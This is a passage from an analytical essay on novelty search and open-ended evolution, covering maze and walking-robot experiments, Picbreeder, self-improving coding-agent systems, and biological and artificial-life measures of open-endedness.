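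The comparison also runs every setting for 500 generations, regardless of how many children each produces. Wiegand describes the version without a population as producing one child at a time, while the others produce 8 to 32. It therefore produces 500 children in total, compared with 4,000 to 16,000 for the others. Comparing the settings after equal numbers of children might change their order.

Two features of the algorithm make it more likely to stall than ordinary novelty search. It chooses parents by comparing children only with one another, so a population isn't penalized for drifting back into a crowded part of the archive. In Lehman and Stanley's original version, the archive counts towards the score. The mutations are also small, moving an artifact by about 0.21 on average, less than half the entry threshold. *Preliminary Analysis of Simple Novelty Search* (Wiegand, 2023) gives some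 theoretical guidance on balancing mutation against the threshold, and shows that breeding some of the new artifacts directly from the archive improves the search.

That later paper uses "saturation" for the state in which an archive fully covers its space, and it concludes that claims that novelty search inherently has no objective are incorrect. For bounded spaces, the entry rule supports much of this conclusion without any experiment. The greatest distance from any place to the archive depends only on the archive and never rises as entries are added, so it is an objective function for archives. It gives no fixed value to a single run, because a run that ends at 6 can improve one archive and add nothing to another. An archive can therefore have a goal that nobody wrote down, even though no artifact in it has one.

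The conclusion is weaker in an unbounded space, where the archive never approaches a complete cover. A curve that levels off there shows that the search has stalled, perhaps because of its settings. Bowman and Grindrod saw an archive's growth slow in an unbounded plane because more and more parents came from the interior, which is the reason Wiegand gives. Choosing parents from the most recent entries sped up growth, but too strong a preference for them left gaps and made the whole archive drift.

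### Even sampling of behaviours

Wiegand measured distances between genomes, the lists of numbers that mutation changes, whereas novelty search normally measures distances between behaviours. He argues that this difference doesn't affect whether an objective exists. It does affect what the search converges to, because a small change to a robot's controller can have a large or negligible effect on what the robot does.

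In *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue on theoretical grounds that novelty search tends towards uniform sampling of the behaviour space, so that in the long run, regions of equal size receive equal numbers of artifacts. In the corridor, for example, if most stored runs end in the left half, runs that end on the right score higher, and selection favours them until the imbalance disappears.

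In the account by Doncieux and colleagues, novelty search converges to uniform sampling of behaviours, which differs from uniform sampling of the parameters that produce them. Bowman and Grindrod, however, describe the result as meaning that the algorithm eventually behaves like a uniform random search of the parameter space. That reading would seem to support a common criticism, reported by Velez and Clune, that novelty search is effectively random or exhaustive search. But if nine out of ten random controllers drive straight into the nearest wall, choosing controllers at random gives a very uneven sample of stopping places. An even sample requires many controllers of kinds that random choice seldom produces.

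The number of neighbours used in the score also matters. *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* (2023) proves that when the neighbours include the entire archive, novelty search is a special case of a method that estimates how densely stored artifacts lie and moves to where the estimate is lowest. This need not spread artifacts evenly, because an average over the whole archive is a poor guide to local gaps. For example, if the stored runs in the 12-unit corridor ended at 0, 1, 11 and 12, a new run at 6 would be 5.5 from them on average. Another run at 0 would average 6 and so score higher, although it copies a run already in the archive. With only the two nearest neighbours, the run at 6 would score 5 and the copy 0.5.

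The choice of distance measure can also mislead novelty search. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, studied behaviours that all lie on a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. They ran novelty search without an archive 20 times in each of four settings, combining either straight-line distance or distance along the spiral with mutations that were either biased outward or unbiased. Only the search with distance along the spiral and unbiased mutations covered the spiral. In the other three, exploration favoured the outer turns.

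An archive of unlimited size corrected the bias, even with the straight-line distance and mutations that tended outward. The population moved out, then back towards the centre as stored runs crowded the outer turns, then out again in ever smaller swings. Archives of 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small to push it all the way back, and consistent success required more than 1,000. Salehi and colleagues therefore reject the usual explanation that an archive works by preventing a search from returning to areas it has already explored, because in their example it works partly by sending the search back to them.

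They caution that a spiral has only one path between any two points, while spaces with more dimensions usually have many. In a simpler bounded space, *BR-NS* (2021) reports that novelty search with an archive of up to 10,000 entries eventually reached every part of the space, and that the archive approached a uniform sample. The evidence supports the claim that novelty search tends to sample a bounded space evenly when the archive is large and the distance measure is suitable. An ordinary run with a small archive may stop well short of even sampling.

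### A population that keeps moving

The population can keep changing even after a search has covered its behaviour space. Doncieux and colleagues examined this in 2020 by measuring evolvability, which they define as how widely and evenly an individual's mutated offspring can cover the behaviour space. To measure it in a maze and with a robotic arm that pushes a ball, they divided the possible end positions into 2,500 cells and produced 5,000 extra offspring from each individual. They counted the cells these offspring reached and calculated how evenly the offspring were spread among those cells. The extra offspring played no part in the search.

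The experiments compared two forms of novelty search, one archiving the most novel offspring and the other archiving random ones, with three alternatives: selection for closeness to a goal or success in reaching it, random selection, and selection for distance from the whole region already explored. Each method ran 20 times in the maze and with the arm, and 100 times on a simpler mathematical problem. Both forms of novelty search kept evolvability high throughout, and individual offspring covered more of the space than under the other methods.

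Rewarding distance from the explored region sometimes raised evolvability at first, but evolvability then fell. Once the population had reached the borders of the space, selection favoured individuals whose offspring stayed there. Novelty search, by contrast, continued to replace individuals quickly, and children still ended up far from their parents long after the search had reached the borders. As recently visited areas became crowded, areas visited earlier scored higher again, which favoured individuals whose offspring could travel far in one mutation.

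To test this explanation, Doncieux and colleagues let novelty search run for a while, then replaced the population with random individuals and stopped updating the record used to calculate novelty. Evolvability dropped and stayed low. When they replaced the population but kept updating the record, evolvability soon recovered. Updating the record therefore seems to cause the high evolvability, at least in these two environments.

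Other researchers have found that novelty search can produce lower evolvability than selection for performance in two-legged walking and in mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that most mutants in such fragile domains fail before they can reach another novel area. One of the maze studies also used a population of only 25.

The archive can approach a settled state while the population never does. Late in a run, however, the population mostly returns to behaviours the search has already found, which is hard to count as continuing novelty. The search also increased evolvability as a by-product, although no individual was scored for it.

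### Exhaustion

A behaviour space with finitely many states can run out of novelty completely. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) gives a short proof for a learning agent that is rewarded for novelty. If the agent keeps returning to every state, it eventually visits each one more than k times. The k nearest neighbours of any state are then copies of it at distance zero, so its novelty score falls to zero. The proof assumes that a novelty-seeking agent keeps returning to every state.

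If the archive has an entry threshold, it then stops growing. If it has none, as in the experiments of Doncieux and colleagues, it keeps growing but only becomes denser, and the program can keep ranking artifacts by ever smaller differences in sparseness.

A search may still take a long time to run out of new behaviours. If a designer measures ten features of behaviour and distinguishes ten levels of each, there are ten billion combinations, more than most searches could visit. The limit also comes from what is measured, not necessarily from what the robots can do. Once robots have reached every stopping place in a corridor, the search would not reward the extra complexity that Lehman and Stanley expected. If the designer also recorded the number of turns, an elaborate route to an old stopping place would count as new, but the search can't add this measurement itself.

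## Experiments that compare search with and without an objective

Experimenters rarely run novelty search until it has nothing new left to find. They usually give it a problem and stop when some artifact solves it. This setup lets them compare novelty search with a search that pursues the solution directly. Lehman and Stanley made the first such comparison in 2008, with robots in mazes. Their longer 2011 paper added variations on the maze and a walking robot.

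### Robots in two mazes

In the maze experiments, a small neural network steered a robot using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed roughly where the exit lay. The networks were evolved with an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with simple networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. Lehman and Stanley compared three versions that differed only in how they scored robots. The first rewarded robots for stopping close to the exit, and the second rewarded them for stopping far from where other robots had stopped. The third gave every robot a random score, to show what the algorithm could achieve without guidance.

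Both mazes have dead ends close to the exit. In the harder maze, the search must go through robots that score much worse than a robot in a dead end before it finds one that gets out. The table shows how many runs produced a successful robot.

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | Not tried |

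(Lehman and Stanley give this figure as 4 instead of 3 later in the same paper.) In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the search for the exit needed 56,334, though individual runs varied widely. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than random scores. The score was at fault, because NEAT produced a robot that solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs once the score changed.

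The bottom row shows that novelty search depended heavily on the maze's outer walls. With two of them removed, a robot could always stop somewhere new by wandering across the empty plain outside. In the enclosed maze, robots soon used up the easy stopping places and had to get past more walls to reach new ones. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 runs could be due to chance.

### Which differences count

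Lehman and Stanley then changed the behaviour space while keeping the hard maze enclosed. They first recorded up to 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last, so 400 numbers described each behaviour. Two robots that stopped in the same corner now counted as different if they had taken different routes. The number of trials the search needed didn't rise significantly, even though it could have spent them on endless variants of useless wandering. Lehman and Stanley's explanation is that erratic routes generally require complicated networks, which NEAT reaches only after trying simpler ones.

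Next they recorded where each robot stopped less precisely, by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, the first with only four squares, and ran the search 40 times with each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. The search was slowest with a grid of 16 squares, where it needed 117,107 trials on average, about three times as many as without a grid.

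The third change hurt performance much more. Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit and rewarded unusual distances. Suppose an early robot stops in a dead end 10 units from the exit. A later robot that stops 10 units away on the correct route does not count as new, so the search may discard a stepping stone. Novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs with this measure, compared with 39 when it used positions.

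Eleven successes is still more than the three or four of the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. The margin is modest, though significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. But this is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because both searches used the same number, the distance to the exit. One rewarded low values and the other rewarded unusual values, so the advantage can't have come from a richer description of what the robots did.

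### Randomly generated mazes

Lehman and Stanley had picked their two mazes because the dead ends made them misleading. In their other 2011 paper, they reduced this selection bias by using 360 randomly generated mazes. A program made each maze by repeatedly splitting empty areas with walls, leaving one gap in each wall so that every point remained reachable. They selected four mazes for each shortest-path length from 10 squares up to nearly 100. The robots followed short evolved programs instead of neural networks. These programs could turn the robot, move it forward, and check whether a wall or the exit lay ahead.

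Each method had 10 runs on each maze, or 3,600 in all, with up to 600 generations per run. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either the search for the exit or random selection. It kept its advantage as the paths grew longer and benefited more from extra generations. This counters the suspicion that the earlier result depended on an unlucky choice of maze.

Every method did worse as the mazes became more complex, and none could reliably solve more than a few of those with a shortest path above 80 squares. Lehman and Stanley tentatively conclude that, beyond some level of difficulty, it may be futile to start from random programs and try to reach a particular distant goal. Novelty search was better at reaching exits of moderate difficulty, but it didn't reliably reach the hardest ones. The mazes were also enclosed, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when robots can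 wander off.

### A robot learning to walk

Walking is harder than steering through a maze because almost every random controller makes a two-legged robot fall over. Scoring by distance then rewards the robot that falls the farthest, but leaning further forward does not lead to walking. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search and a search for distance 50 times each on a simulated robot that had 15 seconds to walk. The best walkers from the novelty runs averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for the distance runs. The single best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the search for distance. About 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait, whereas more than 40% of the distance runs settled on a robot that took fewer than four steps.

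The two searches used different information this time. Novelty search compared the robots' positions at every second, while the objective-based search used only the distance at the end. Lehman and Stanley defend this difference by arguing that the distance score could not use the additional positions without favouring some style of walking.

Their novelty measure also favours distance, for a reason they don't discuss. They squared each robot's displacement before comparing robots, to match the squared distance score. Displacements of 1, 2, 4 and 5 metres became 1, 4, 16 and 25, so the gap is 3 between the two short walks and 9 between the two long ones, although both pairs are a metre apart. The measure then squares these gaps, so the extra metre counts nine times as much for the long walks. On an open floor, a robot that walks farther than all earlier ones in some direction also ends somewhere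 new. Novelty search still rewarded new ways of falling, which the distance score did not, and this may well have helped it to get started. But its score also increased with distance, so the walking experiment is a weaker test of abandoning the goal than the mazes are.

### Adding the goal back

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), tested ways of combining novelty with closeness to the exit. They ran each method 30 times in each of six mazes, for a total of 180 runs per method. The mazes differed in how misleading they were and in how much of the space a robot could ignore on its way out. That share was about 30% in their version of the hard maze, about 85% in a maze with narrow corridors, and 99.5% in one that opened onto a plain.

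Two ways of combining novelty and closeness produced more successful runs than either score alone, and they did about equally well. One added the two scores with equal weight. The other was a standard method for problems with several objectives, which prefers robots that no other robot beats on both scores. But a sum that gave novelty three-quarters of the weight was hardly better than novelty alone.

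Gomes and colleagues also measured variety by dividing each maze into 100 regions and calculating how evenly the robots' stopping places were spread among them. The multi-objective method explored almost as evenly as pure novelty search. In these mazes, putting the goal back into the score helped the search find the exit and reduced variety only slightly.

The results also depend on how the goal is combined with novelty. In another method, a robot received credit for novelty only if it stopped at least as close to the exit as the median robot of its generation. This worked better than pure novelty search in the less misleading mazes and worse in the most misleading ones. If the route out first leads away from the exit, robots on that route stop too far away to get any credit, however new their behaviour is. When the scores for novelty and closeness are added together instead, a sufficiently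 unusual robot can survive a bad score for closeness.

According to Gomes and colleagues, earlier studies had found that novelty search does poorly in vast behaviour spaces because it spends so much effort on regions irrelevant to the task. Lehman and Stanley's search succeeded with 400 numbers per robot, but those numbers described routes through an enclosed maze, where walls limited what a robot could do. The open plain needs only two numbers per robot, yet nearly all of it is useless for finding the exit. How much of the space is irrelevant, and how easily a search can drift into it, predict difficulty better than the number of measurements does.

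All six tests were mazes, and Gomes and colleagues warn that the best balance between novelty and the goal could depend on the task. Their results still count against the general advice to ignore a goal one has. They leave open the harder question of what to do when nobody can tell how close an artifact is to the goal, since a robot's distance from a maze exit can always be measured.

### Pictures bred by taste

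The picture-breeding site Picbreeder had no overall objective. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe how it worked in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and received a new set of offspring. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that computed the colour of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The NEAT algorithm produced the offspring by altering the parents' networks.

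Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including faces, cars and butterflies. If a picture of an egg produced something like a teapot, for example, the visitor could switch to breeding teapots. Lehman and Stanley report that visitors who set out to breed a particular kind of image often failed and became frustrated, although other people found the same kinds of image while looking for something else.

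That observation doesn't come from a controlled experiment, so the visitors who had a target may have differed from the others in patience or starting point. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley did a more direct test in 2011. They took pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had already found, made each one the goal, and ran the same algorithm with the same kind of network. Lehman and Stanley report that the algorithm could not effectively breed the pictures again, even with the exact result specified. The networks could draw these pictures, since Picbreeder had already produced them.

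This doesn't show that breeding without a goal is a better way to reach those pictures. If visitors could have ended up with any of 10,000 recognisable pictures, all equally likely, a new run of Picbreeder would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a given one, so it would almost certainly fail the same test. Woolley and Stanley's algorithm had to produce a specific picture, while Picbreeder's visitors only needed to find something they liked. To compare the two fairly, an experimenter would have to either run Picbreeder again and wait for the same picture, or count any recognisable picture as a success for the goal-directed search.

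Picbreeder's visitors also had goals. A person who has just seen a teapot in a picture of an egg has a goal for the next few generations. But no single goal lasted from the first blob to the final picture. Picbreeder can therefore support a claim about destinations fixed at the outset, but not one about selection without any purpose.

In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley built similar changes of goal into POET, the obstacle-course program. An agent that learns on one course can transfer to another and continue learning there. They reported that direct optimisation alone failed on many of the courses that POET solved, and that the transfers were essential. But each agent always had an objective, which was to do well on its current course, so POET's advantage came from switching between objectives.

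### The same picture from two networks

Kumar and colleagues avoid one weakness of these comparisons by looking at two networks that both succeed. They took the Picbreeder network that draws a skull and trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull. The second network started with random weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then adjusted them step by step to reduce the error in colour at each point. The two pictures look identical.

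The networks are small enough that Kumar and colleagues could display each internal neuron's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the later layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of unrelated patterns, and symmetry appears only in its final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this disorganised arrangement a "fractured entangled representation" because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces that interfere with one another.

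They then varied single weights and redrew the skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink, whereas every weight they varied in the trained network distorted the skull in a meaningless way. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images. They also checked whether the trained network had a hidden order, for example by changing many weights together in random directions, and still found disorder.

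This result bears on open-endedness more directly than a count of solved mazes does, because a network that can open the skull's mouth without distorting the rest of the image is a better starting point for further changes, whatever their aim. But the two networks differed in more than whether a goal guided their production. The Picbreeder network grew by small additions, while gradient descent began with a complete layout and random weights. Breeding also involved repeated selection among altered copies, which gradient descent did not, and this may have favoured orderly networks for a reason unrelated to goals. A network whose image fell apart under small changes would have produced ugly offspring for visitors to choose from, so its line would tend to end.

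Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder. They think it might produce less disorder if it were used to seek novelty instead of a single target, and they expect similar disorder from evolutionary algorithms that pursue one fixed objective. Testing whether the disorder comes from the method or the fixed target would require running one method both with and without a target, but they note that nobody has yet established an open-ended form of gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley are among the paper's authors, so it isn't independent support for their earlier work. It is a position paper about very small networks, and it extends its argument to large language models only by analogy.

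### Programs that rewrite themselves

More recent experiments use language models to make the variations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which the system scores on a benchmark of programming tasks. The system archives every version that can still edit code and picks the parents of later versions from this archive. Unlike novelty search, it doesn't use the archive to calculate how new an agent is.

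After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The smaller gain on the full set suggests that part of the improvement was specific to those 50 tasks.

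Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that each agent modified only the latest working version. The full system did better on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of its best agent, at the 4th and 56th steps, scored below their parents. These agents were stepping stones that a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded.

Both versions have the same objective, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as a comparison with and without "open-ended exploration". The full system makes more use of the objective. It tends to choose parents with high scores and few offspring, while leaving every agent in the archive some chance. The version without an archive takes the latest working agent, whatever its score. Zhang and colleagues observe that one poor modification then hampers everything that follows. Their result therefore shows the value of being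 able to return to earlier agents, and perhaps of choosing among them by score. One could measure what the low-scoring agents contribute by comparing the full system with a version that always modifies the best agent so far, but neither of the two main baselines does this.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that the procedure for making improvements can change too. Its experiments again include a version without an archive, in which each new agent replaces the previous one, so the comparison has the same limitation.

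The label "open-ended" is now also applied to systems that optimise an objective. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, use two language-model agents to rewrite an optimisation program and sometimes the agents' own instructions. Their system favours parents with high scores and few offspring, and after 100 steps it returns the program with the highest score. In one run, the scores at the main turning points went from 0.877 to 0.920, back to 0.877, up to 0.918 and then to 0.971. The drop suggests that keeping weaker programs can lead to better ones. The search still has an objective, and Yu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They use "open-ended" to mean never-ending innovation, which they attribute to the agents' ability to modify themselves.

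Zhang and colleagues suggest that the set of tasks could evolve along with the agents, which would free the system from a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes". By that standard, the experiment that removes the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine compares two searches that aren't yet fully open-ended.

### The goal in the behaviour space

In the maze experiments, the experimenters did not use the exit to select robots, but they still checked every robot against it to decide when to stop and to count successes. Without the exit as a goal, there would have been no successes to count, so the search could not have scored 39 out of 40. Judging by variety instead would not be neutral either, because novelty search tends to spread robots evenly over the maze.

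A critic can also argue that the goal affects the selection rule through the behaviour space. Lehman and Stanley explain that they recorded where a robot stopped because "what is important is reaching a certain location". They also advise designers to ignore differences in behaviour that are unrelated to the objective, which designers can do only if they know the objective.

The behaviour space contains only part of the goal, however. Recording final positions builds in the assumption that position matters, but not which position is the goal. If the exit were in one of 100 equal regions of the maze, identifying that region would take about 6.6 bits of information, and the list of final positions supplies none of them. The robots' sensors do point to the exit, but they do so whether the search rewards novelty or closeness to the exit. An experimenter could check the record of a single novelty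 run against 100 different exits, whereas a search that rewards closeness would have to start again for each.

The test that described robots by their distance from the exit put the exit's location into the behaviour space. If novelty search had succeeded because its behaviour description contained information about the goal, this version should have done best. It solved the maze in 11 runs, against 39 for the version that used only positions. The position description helped because it kept different places distinct, and a designer with no particular exit in mind might have chosen it too.

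So the objection shows that someone's purpose shaped the search, but not that the search aimed at the exit. It is stronger for the walking robot, because the novelty measure itself gave extra weight to long walks. It would be weaker if the designer had no task for the robot and wanted to see everything it could do, but then there would be no success rate to compare with that of a goal-directed search.

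The experiments also do not settle whether novelty is an objective. Gomes and colleagues describe novelty search as having a "dynamic objective", while Lehman and Stanley describe the same algorithm as having none. If novelty is an objective, one objective beat another in the hard maze, and the success of the mixed scores shows that two objectives can beat one. If it is not, a search without an objective beat a search with one, and a little guidance improved it. Both descriptions fit the same results, so running more mazes would not decide between them.

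## What evolving populations, natural and artificial, show

Nobody chose a behaviour space for natural evolution or checked each organism against a goal, so it looks like the clearest case of a process without a destination. Lehman and Stanley treat it as one because it isn't searching for any final organism. They also argue that if evolution had a single fixed goal, either the goal would be deceptive and progress would stall, or evolution would reach it and stop innovating. Evolution has kept innovating, so they conclude that it has no such goal.

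The dilemma leaves out objectives that have no end point. The agent in the insatiable bandit has one fixed objective, makes steady progress on it and never finishes. Continuing innovation is therefore evidence against a destination but not against an objective function. The example of the whales also showed that complex organisms can reproduce slowly and still be under strong selection within their way of life. Lehman and Stanley themselves describe evolution as optimising reproduction while it explores many ways of life, though they say reproduction has little to do with what makes the results interesting.

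### What natural selection maximises

The geneticist R. A. Fisher gave the maximising view its best-known form in 1930, in what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In a simplified version, type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and each of its members leaves wᵢ offspring, with an average of w̄ over all types. After one generation, the share of type i is pᵢwᵢ/w̄, and the average has changed by

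$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\sum_i p_i (w_i - \bar w)^2}{\bar w}$$

The change in average offspring number over one generation is the variance in offspring number divided by the average, so it can't be negative. If half the population leaves three offspring each and the other half leaves one, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. One generation later, the three-offspring type makes up three-quarters of the population and the average is 2.5. The average keeps rising until only that type remains. As long as each type's offspring number wᵢ stays the same, these numbers are an objective function that selection maximises.

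Conditions seldom stay the same, because other organisms are part of each organism's environment. Suppose a short tree in a forest of short trees produces 10 seedlings, and a tall tree there produces 12 because it gets more light. In a forest of tall trees, which shade one another and have trunks to maintain, a tall tree produces 8 and a short one 5. Tall trees do better in both forests, so they take over, and the average number of seedlings per tree falls from 10 to 8. Fisher attributed only part of the change in fitness to selection, and held that a worsening environment, including better competitors, keeps cancelling the gain. George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher's theorem holds when read as a statement about what selection would do if the environment stayed constant.

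The trees have a fixed ranking, with tall above short, but in 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a natural case without one. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males, which resemble females, sneak into the territories of orange ones. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common. A fixed score would have to put orange above blue, blue above yellow and yellow above orange, which is impossible. Fitness here is a selection criterion but not an objective function, because it must depend on both the organism and its surroundings, just as sparseness depends on both the artifact and the archive.

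The biologist Alan Grafen defends a version of the maximising view that allows for much of this. His formal Darwinism programme links the equations for changing gene frequencies to an optimisation problem, in which each organism acts as if it were choosing the behaviour with the highest inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. This helps explain why eyes and wings look designed for a purpose. But it concerns how well organisms suit the conditions in which selection acts on them, and doesn't identify any organisms that evolution as a whole is moving towards.

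A laboratory can keep the environment closer to constant. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues discuss an experiment in which twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have been evolving for more than 60,000 generations. A power law best describes their fitness, which rises more and more slowly but with no upper limit. The absence of a limit is inferred from the fitted curve, and fitness could still level off later. In several populations, a type's success has come to depend on how common it is, and in one case the bacteria specialised on different resources, with some feeding on what others released. Each population began with a single ancestor, so these dependencies arose during the experiment. Evolution therefore changed the bacteria's environment even under steady laboratory conditions.

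### A trend without a preference

Evolution can seem to have a direction, from single cells to large animals, even if it has no destination. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this trend can arise without any preference for complexity. Life began near a lower limit of complexity, since nothing much simpler than the simplest cell can live on its own, so lineages that changed at random could spread only toward greater complexity.

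A small model shows the effect. Every lineage starts at level 0, the simplest. In each round it moves up or down one level with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 stays there when it would have moved down. Of 16 lineages, on average six will be at level 0 after four rounds, four at level 1, four at level 2, and one each at levels 3 and 4. The average level rises to about 1.2 after those four rounds and about 7.5 after 100, although 0 is still the most common level. Gould made the same point about bacteria, which continue to dominate life by most measures.

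This is a passive trend. In a driven trend, something favours greater complexity at every level of complexity. The biologist Daniel McShea proposed telling the two apart by comparing ancestors well above the lower limit of complexity with their descendants. If the trend is passive, the descendants should be simpler about as often as more complex. Dolson and colleagues write that complexity in the biosphere appears to be growing without bound, but that the mechanisms are in dispute. Until that dispute is settled, the growth is poor evidence that evolution favours complexity, let alone aims at it.

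### Progress away from a starting point

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn proposed a similar direction for human knowledge. He described science as developing from primitive beginnings towards an ever more detailed understanding of nature, but not towards a final truth, and compared this to Darwin's removal of purpose from evolution. In a 1969 postscript, he suggested that someone shown two undated theories from the same field could usually tell which came later, because the later theory would tend to predict more accurately, solve more problems and cover more specialised matters.

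Direction without a destination is therefore possible, but "away from the start" isn't enough to define it, because drift also leads away from the start. The marker that moves left or right at the toss of a coin is typically about 10 places from its starting point after 100 steps, and nobody would call that progress. Drift differs from direction in what an observer can tell when the starting point is hidden. An observer who saw the marker at 14 at one moment and at 17 at another couldn't tell which came first, because a path from 14 to 17 is exactly as likely as the same path in reverse. Kuhn's observer can put theories in order from their content alone, but an observer in Gould's model could not order two stages of a lineage far above the lower limit.

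Kuhn attributes the order to scientists choosing between theories. They want a new theory to solve problems the old one could not solve and to keep most of what the old one could do. Drift has no such requirement. Kuhn held that the list of problems changes, and that a revolution can discard questions as well as answer them. If the list were fixed, the number of problems solved would be an objective function, and it would have a destination, since the work would be complete when every problem on the list was solved.

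When the standard changes, a process can improve at every step and still return to an earlier stage. Each type of lizard that becomes the most common is better suited to the current population than the type it replaces, yet after three replacements the first type is the most common again. A definition based on Kuhn's account therefore needs a comparison by which each new stage is better than the last, and some assurance that earlier stages won't become better again later. Keeping most of what has already been achieved makes a return less likely but doesn't rule it out, since small losses can add up. Even with that assurance, the definition wouldn't be sufficient for open-endedness. A process that counts upwards would meet it, since anyone can tell that 17 comes after 14, but counting produces nothing worth attention.

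### Counting what persists

Researchers in artificial life needed a test they could apply to a running system. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) defined statistics for comparing software worlds with the fossil record. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used those statistics to sort evolving systems into classes.

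The experimenter decides what counts as a component, such as a genotype or a family of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by 1 for every time step in which it exists, on the assumption that useful innovations last. Diversity D is the number of components present, and mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by D. If three genotypes are present and have existed for 5, 3 and 1 steps, diversity is 3 and mean activity is (5 + 3 + 1)/3 = 3. New activity covers only components whose counters have just reached the level at which persistence begins to suggest usefulness.

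A component can also last by luck. To estimate how much activity luck alone would produce, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation, a copy with births and deaths at the same moments but with the parents and the dead picked at random. They then subtracted the shadow's activity from the simulation's.

They applied this method to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate in a world of limited resources. For the biosphere they used two fossil records, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

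| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo with extreme mutation rates, and every shadow |
| 2, bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3, unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo never reached class 3, and Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time did. However, they had no shadow for the fossil record and instead assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils had shown its adaptive value. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which can make diversity seem to rise. Both points weaken the claim that the biosphere's growth was unbounded and adaptive, but they don't change the result for Echo, whose diversity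 stayed bounded.

A statistic counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value grows at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass every limit. Sigaud and colleagues, by contrast, accept even logarithmic growth. Dolson and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly judged boundedness by whether a line on a graph seems to flatten. They recommend fitting several curves and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit.

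Simple systems soon passed the test. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models that ended with unbounded evolutionary activity. He called their success underwhelming and concluded that open-endedness must involve something more. Arend Hintze later presented a simple evolving program that he claimed met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) reports that Hintze concluded researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness. Researchers could instead continue pursuing it and measure several things separately.

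### Four measures in place of one verdict

Dolson and colleagues took that course in 2019 with MODES, short for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems. They treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. In place of a shadow, they usually apply a persistence filter, which counts a component only if it still has descendants after a chosen number of generations. They then calculate four quantities from the components that pass:

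- change, the number that were absent from the previous set of survivors;
- novelty, the number that were absent from every earlier set;
- complexity, the largest number of useful sites in any genome, where a site is useful if removing it lowers fitness;
- ecology, the Shannon entropy of the survivors, which is higher when there are more types in more equal shares.

Suppose components A and B passed last time, C passed earlier, and B, C and D pass now. Change is 2, because C and D did not pass last time, and novelty is 1, because only D has never passed before. If B, C and D have equal shares, ecology is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. A population of lizards that cycled through its three types would keep showing change but would soon show no novelty.

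Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on 20-bit strings evolving towards higher scores on a fixed, rugged fitness function. In the standard version, change and novelty fell almost to zero, and complexity rose to the limit set by the strings' length. When strings lost fitness for resembling one another, change and ecology rose but final novelty did not, probably because the population was returning to strings that had appeared before.

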